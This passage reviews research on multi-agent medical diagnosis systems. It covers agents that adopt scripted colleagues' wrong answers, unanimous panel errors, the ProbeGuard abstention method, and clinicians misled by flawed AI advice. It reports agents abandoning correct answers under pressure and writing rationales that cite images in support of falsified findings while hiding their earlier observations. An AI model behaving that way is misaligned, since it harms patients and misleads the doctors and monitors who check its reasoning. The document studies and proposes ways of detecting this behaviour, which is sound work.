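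The single mistaken colleague in the first row gave no reasons for its answer, so that row doesn't show that one mistaken colleague is harmless. On a harder set of MedQA questions, one colleague that tied its wrong answer to details of the patient's case persuaded the agent about 73% of the time, and two such colleagues did so about 85% of the time. One agent with a plausible argument had roughly the same effect as two agents with weaker arguments.

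The result was similar with images. The researchers showed the agent 150 chest X-rays of patients with a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, and asked whether a device was present. By itself, the agent was right on 143. After two "senior radiologists" gave the wrong answer, it changed its answer on 85 of those 143, or 59%. When the same wrong claim came from an automated screening system instead of colleagues, the agent gave the wrong answer on only one of the 150 images.

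On another set of chest X-rays, however, a false screening result raised the share of wrong answers from 40% to 70%, so the agent's trust in a source varied with the task. In a third test, on whether seriously ill patients would die in the hospital, two scripted senior colleagues prevailed in all 115 cases the researchers counted.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) found the same copying outside medicine. In 49 of 51 cases in which an agent switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the wrong answer from the message it had received. If the messages had merely confused the agents, their new answers would probably have varied more. Labeling the source as a teammate or a tool, or leaving it unlabeled, made no significant difference, which is another reason to doubt that titles alone cause agents to defer. For two of the three models, most comparisons on one of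 the two question sets ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points. For the third model and on the other set, the samples were often too small to tell.

### When following colleagues is reasonable

Scripted colleagues that are always wrong make any change of mind look like a failure. In a real panel, the colleagues are often right. Suppose three agents choose between two diagnoses and are each right 70% of the time, independently. If two of them disagree with the third, the probability that the two are right is

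(0.3 × 0.7²) / (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.70

The outvoted agent should then switch, because an agent that never gave way to two colleagues would lose many useful corrections. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* describes 487 instances in which agents changed their answers only after reading their colleagues' full reasoning. Some changes corrected an error, some introduced one, and some replaced one wrong answer with another.

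The calculation assumes that the two colleagues are independent, but their answers would also match if they shared a mistake or one copied the other. The outvoted agent can't tell which happened just by looking at the answers, so it has to go back to the patient's data to decide whether to trust its colleagues.

An agent's written reasons may not reveal whether it deferred to a false finding. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) is a small pilot study in which imaging agents read an image and then received a false finding. The study divided the resulting errors into 11 groups by model and condition. In ten groups, no agent mentioned that the finding conflicted with the image, and in the last, 2 of 13 did. In each group, 67% to 100% of the rationales cited the image as support for the wrong answer.

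One agent first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had their normal dome shape. After receiving the false claim, it reported that the dome shape was gone and the lungs were overexpanded. A judge that read only the second rationale would see what looked like an independent observation supporting the error, and would not see the agent's earlier observation.

### Limiting and detecting copying

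Changing the instructions can reduce copying. On 120 hard MedQA questions, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found that agents adopted the planted answer 64% of the time under ordinary instructions. Warning agents that colleagues might be wrong lowered the rate to 37%, and asking them for a critical review lowered it to 12%. But these instructions could also make agents reject good advice, just as the critic in Almasoud's debate had to object to correct diagnoses. A fair test would also measure how often agents reject correct answers from colleagues.

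The researchers also built a "referee", which asks an agent the same question again in private, without showing it the discussion. It flags an agent that agreed with the other agents in the discussion but gives a different answer alone. They compared the referee with a judge that read only the discussion and looked for signs of copying.

On MedQA, the judge found 14 of 15 copied answers and raised no false alarms. But on 35 chest X-rays, it raised a false alarm in 94% of the cases without copying, compared with 13% for the referee. The judge had not received the images, so it could not tell whether an agent agreed because of its colleagues or because of what it saw. The 35 images came from only ten patients, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

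The referee detects influence, whether good or bad. In a control test where the colleagues gave the right answer, it still flagged 7 of 65 cases. Under the referee's rule, a flag in these cases means that the agent disagreed with the right answer in private and then accepted it in the discussion. A flag is therefore a reason to recheck the case, but not to restore the agent's private answer automatically.

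If a panel's agents all answer before reading one another's messages, the panel already has the private answers the referee needs. Storing them takes almost no resources and lets a judge or a doctor see who changed position and when. In the adrenal case, the final count of five votes for gastroenteritis would then appear next to the original split of three to two.

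## Unanimous errors and deciding when not to answer

Storing the agents' first answers exposes an error only if at least one agent disagreed at the start. If all five agents in the adrenal case answer chronic gastroenteritis, no vote or judge limited to their answers can give another diagnosis, and a consensus loop that stops at agreement ends before any discussion. Even a judge that can write its own diagnosis may make the same mistake.

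The system therefore needs either information from outside the candidate pool or a way to detect when it should abstain, which means giving no answer and passing the case to a doctor.

### How often everyone is wrong

Wang and colleagues counted these errors on four sets of exam questions. They drew eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small model.

| Question set | Unanimous in the first round | Wrong when unanimous | Unanimous errors among all questions |
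|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro (medicine) | 59% | 17.7% | 10% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% | 12% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% | 23% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. Even a perfect judge would get these questions wrong if it could only choose among the answers it was given, and they make up about eight of every 100 MedQA questions.

Better models make fewer errors overall, but they may not make fewer unanimous ones. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers whenever a model got a science or trivia question wrong. They called the error "self-consistent" if all 15 meant the same as the first. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Those models date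 from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

Adding a different model should help more than adding samples from the same one. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure leaves out questions on which Llama made the same error some of the time, and Llama was also the larger model. Models from different companies can still agree on a wrong answer. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), when GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed, their answer was wrong 8.7% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 22.4% on another.

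### Using the record of how agreement formed

Wang and colleagues built ProbeGuard, which adds to a consensus system a step that decides whether to report the panel's answer or abstain. ProbeGuard first calculates 34 features from the system's log, which contains every round's answers, rationales and retrieved documents. These features include how often the leading answer changed and how long a minority answer kept a supporter.

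One feature is the average agreement over all rounds. If five, then six, then all eight agents support the leading answer, the average is (5/8 + 6/8 + 8/8) / 3, or 0.79. If all eight agree immediately, it is 1. The final vote is unanimous in both cases, but slow agreement is more often wrong. The error rate on MedQA rose from 13.4% for immediate agreement to 58.2% for questions settled in the fourth round.

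The researchers tested the features by combining them into one score and measuring how well it separated right final answers from wrong ones. The measure works like rank AUC but compares answers to different questions, and a value of 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The combined score reached 0.696 on MedQA, compared with 0.512 for the level of agreement in the final vote.

That comparison overstates the combined score's advantage. The system stops as soon as all the agents agree, so final agreement is nearly always 100% and cannot distinguish one case from another. The share of agents that agreed in the first round, which any panel can record without extra work, reached 0.677. On the MMLU-Pro medical questions, the gap was even smaller, at 0.704 against 0.698. The agents' independent first answers apparently already contain most of the useful information in the log.

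### Testing a unanimous answer

If the agents agree immediately, the log has no later rounds to examine. ProbeGuard then uses two other tests.

The first test measures whether the rationales support one another. A program extracts the concluding sentences from each rationale, and a small language model estimates eᵢⱼ, the probability that conclusion i implies conclusion j. Then

rationale agreement = average of min(eᵢⱼ, eⱼᵢ) over all pairs of rationales

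Taking the smaller value means two conclusions count as agreeing only if each implies the other. Eight rationales make 28 pairs. If three rationales have pair scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the rationale agreement is the mean, 0.5.

One hypothesis is that agents that agree on a correct answer will cite the same mechanism, while agents that agree on a wrong one will each give a different justification. The evidence for this is weak. Rationale agreement separated right from wrong unanimous answers with a score of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on MMLU-Pro.

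Models can also give different reasons for right answers. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to answer 150 MedQA questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts that either model listed appeared on both lists. A single model also listed mostly different concepts when asked the same question again. Rationales vary so much, perhaps partly because of wording, that a difference between them is a poor sign of error.

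ProbeGuard's second test looks for evidence against the panel's answer:

1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence that could contradict the answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents.
3. All the agents answer again with these documents in view. Their instructions are to re-examine the answer but to change it only if the evidence warrants it.

The result is the keep rate:

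κ = number of agents that keep the original answer / total number of agents

If six of eight agents keep their answer, κ is 0.75.

In one published case, a patient who had been in the hospital for a week after a stroke developed pneumonia. All eight agents assumed in their rationales that the infection was caught outside the hospital, and they named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of such pneumonia. Agents that make the same mistake can therefore also share the reasons for it. The search queries were about hospital-acquired pneumonia, and after reading the results all eight agents switched to the correct answer, *Staphylococcus aureus*, for a keep rate of 0. The hospital stay had been in the question from the beginning, and the search drew the agents' attention to it.

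Across MedQA, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, this test changed the majority's answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the panel had been unanimously wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. Control experiments on MedQA suggest that the agents responded to the evidence rather than the pressure. The same instruction without documents changed none of the 746 majorities, and unrelated documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

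Still, most unanimous errors remained. On MedQA, the majority answer changed in 14 of the 100 wrong cases and in about 27 of the 646 right ones. Adopting the new answers would therefore have lowered accuracy, even if all 14 wrong answers had become right. But a change raises the chance that the original answer was wrong from 13% to about 34%, so it is a reason to involve a doctor.

ProbeGuard puts the keep rate and the rationale agreement on a common scale and adds them. The sum separated right from wrong unanimous answers on MedQA with a score of 0.685. A much simpler signal, the average probability the model assigned to the words it wrote, scored 0.680, and all three together reached 0.730. If a builder has access to the model's probabilities, it makes sense to try those first, because the search for counter-evidence took a median of 114 seconds per question on top of the 72 seconds the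 system needed to answer.

### Setting the threshold for abstaining

The score ranks the panel's answers by how trustworthy they seem, but the builder still has to decide how high a score is high enough. ProbeGuard sets this threshold with past questions whose answers are known. The user first chooses α, the highest acceptable error rate among the questions the system answers. For each possible threshold, a program counts the n past questions that score above it and the E errors among them, then calculates

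p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ E)

This is the probability of getting E errors or fewer if each of the n answers had a chance α of being wrong. A very small p means the true error rate is probably below α.

The program tries 20 thresholds for questions on which the agents were unanimous at once and 20 for those on which they reached agreement later. If the agents never agree, the system always abstains. Some of the 40 tests could pass by luck, so the program divides an overall 5% risk of a false pass among them, requiring p ≤ 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125 for each. Among the thresholds that pass, the program picks the one that lets the system answer the most questions.

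Suppose the limit is 15% and 200 past questions score above a threshold. An error rate of exactly 15% would produce 30 errors on average. If the program finds 15 errors, p is 0.0010 and the threshold passes. With 16 errors, p is 0.0021 and it fails. The observed error rate must be 7.5% or lower to support a 15% limit. With only 100 past questions, the threshold passes with at most four errors.

Wang and colleagues tested this on the unanimous MedQA questions by setting the threshold on a random half and applying it to the other half, repeating the process 50 times. With a 15% limit on the error rate, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions on average, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. No run exceeded the limit. The answered questions were about 32% of all MedQA questions.

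Abstaining this often withholds many correct answers. If these averages held across all 746 unanimous questions, the system would answer about 413 and get 37 of them wrong. It would decline the other 333, although the panel was right on about 270 of them. Doctors would have to review roughly four right answers to catch each wrong one.

Much of this caution came from a shortage of data. The unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time overall, which already met the 15% limit, but half of the questions were too few to prove it. With 50 errors among 373 questions, p is about 0.2. When the researchers added more unanimous questions of the same kind to the half that set the threshold, the system could answer 89.2% of the unanimous questions under the 15% limit, but only 21.9% under a 10% limit.

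### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the error rate among answered questions stays below the chosen limit. It assumes that past and future questions are independent draws from the same population, so it does not carry over to hospital patients when the threshold was set on exam questions. A hospital would need to set its own threshold using past cases with confirmed diagnoses, and reset it if its patients or the model changed. Even two exams can differ too much to share one threshold. When Wang and colleagues pooled MedQA with the medical questions from MMLU-Pro, no threshold passed at any error limit they tried.

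The guarantee also covers only the average error rate. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Of those that ProbeGuard allowed the system to report, 19.1% were wrong, which is above the 15% limit. In endocrinology, 4.0% of the reported answers were wrong. These rates are rough because each specialty had only about 30 to 60 questions, but a hospital could not assume that one threshold protects all its patients equally.

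ProbeGuard's results come from eight samples of one small model at a time, so they may not carry over to panels that mix larger models. The effect of counter-evidence also varied by model. With Llama-3.1-8B, counter-evidence changed the majority answer in 54.2% of wrong unanimous cases but also in up to 28.3% of right ones. Free-text diagnosis may be harder still. On a multiple-choice question, the model can look for evidence supporting the other listed options, but for a real patient it would first have to think of the disease the whole panel missed.

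Asking the model to decide when to abstain is simpler but unreliable. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites work by Cocchieri and colleagues in which models often committed to an answer even when given an explicit option to abstain. The wording of that option also matters. In *CLEAR* (2026), models abstained most often when they could reject all the answers, less often when they had to admit not knowing, and least often when they had to ask for help, which is what a panel in a hospital would need to do.

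### What wrong advice does to doctors

Abstaining would matter less if doctors reliably caught the AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

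The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how much worse flawed advice is than no advice. The average also includes the three cases without planted errors. If performance on those was unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

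Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category, and 45.5% when it suggested a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

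Withholding an AI's wrong answer helps, but doctors still don't work as they would have without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The table covers the decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few where it was right but withheld.

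| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the AI abstained, clinicians no longer gave more unneeded treatments than they did without AI, but they still missed more needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took an abstention as a sign that the disease was absent, although all had confirmed beforehand that it was not. Clinicians with experience of decision-support tools missed only slightly more treatments than they did without AI, so practice may help. A panel that abstains should at least name the diseases it could not rule out.

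### What to show the clinician

Showing people a unanimous vote count can discourage them from checking the answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), members of the public predicted things such as a person's income bracket, then saw advice from several AI systems. When three systems unanimously gave wrong advice, participants who had first been right kept their answer only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 60% to 75% when the systems were split two to one. When five systems were closely split, participants became less confident and their accuracy did not improve.

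Agreement can persuade people even when it carries no information. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI that assessed the photos and the specifications separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not its two assessments agreed. Showing people that the assessments agreed made them less likely to overrule wrong advice; they did so 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. Showing them a disagreement had no effect, perhaps because the display did not explain what the disagreement meant.

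Neither experiment involved doctors or diagnoses, but both suggest that a vote count needs an explanation of how reliable it is. A display should show how the agents voted before reading one another's answers, how many different models cast those votes, and how often similar votes have been wrong on past cases.

The display should also include the dissenting rationales, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. If there is no dissent, the doctor needs the findings that the panel's diagnosis fails to explain, and any evidence that a search turned up against it. For the unanimous version of the adrenal case, the display might read:

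> The system is not reporting a diagnosis. All five agents answered chronic gastroenteritis, but they are copies of one model. In similar past cases, such votes were wrong 13% of the time. Gastroenteritis does not explain the darkened skin or the high potassium. Primary adrenal insufficiency would explain both and has not been ruled out.

Wang and colleagues propose attaching the counter-evidence and the record of dissent to every case that ProbeGuard refers to a doctor, but they have not tested whether doctors find these useful. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, which involved 70 US physicians. A version of GPT-4 diagnosed each case, then listed where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their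 own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The trial did not test the list separately from the AI's advice, so the list's contribution is unknown. When physicians answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted the AI.

The AI alone scored 87% in that trial, so following it usually helped. But when a panel is unanimously wrong, a doctor who has already written down a diagnosis may be more likely to notice the error. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view.

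The doctor's opinion can also influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, but in only 3% when the AI answered first. An AI's agreement with a doctor is therefore weak evidence that the doctor is right if the AI has already read the doctor's opinion. The doctor and the panel should each record a diagnosis before seeing the other's.
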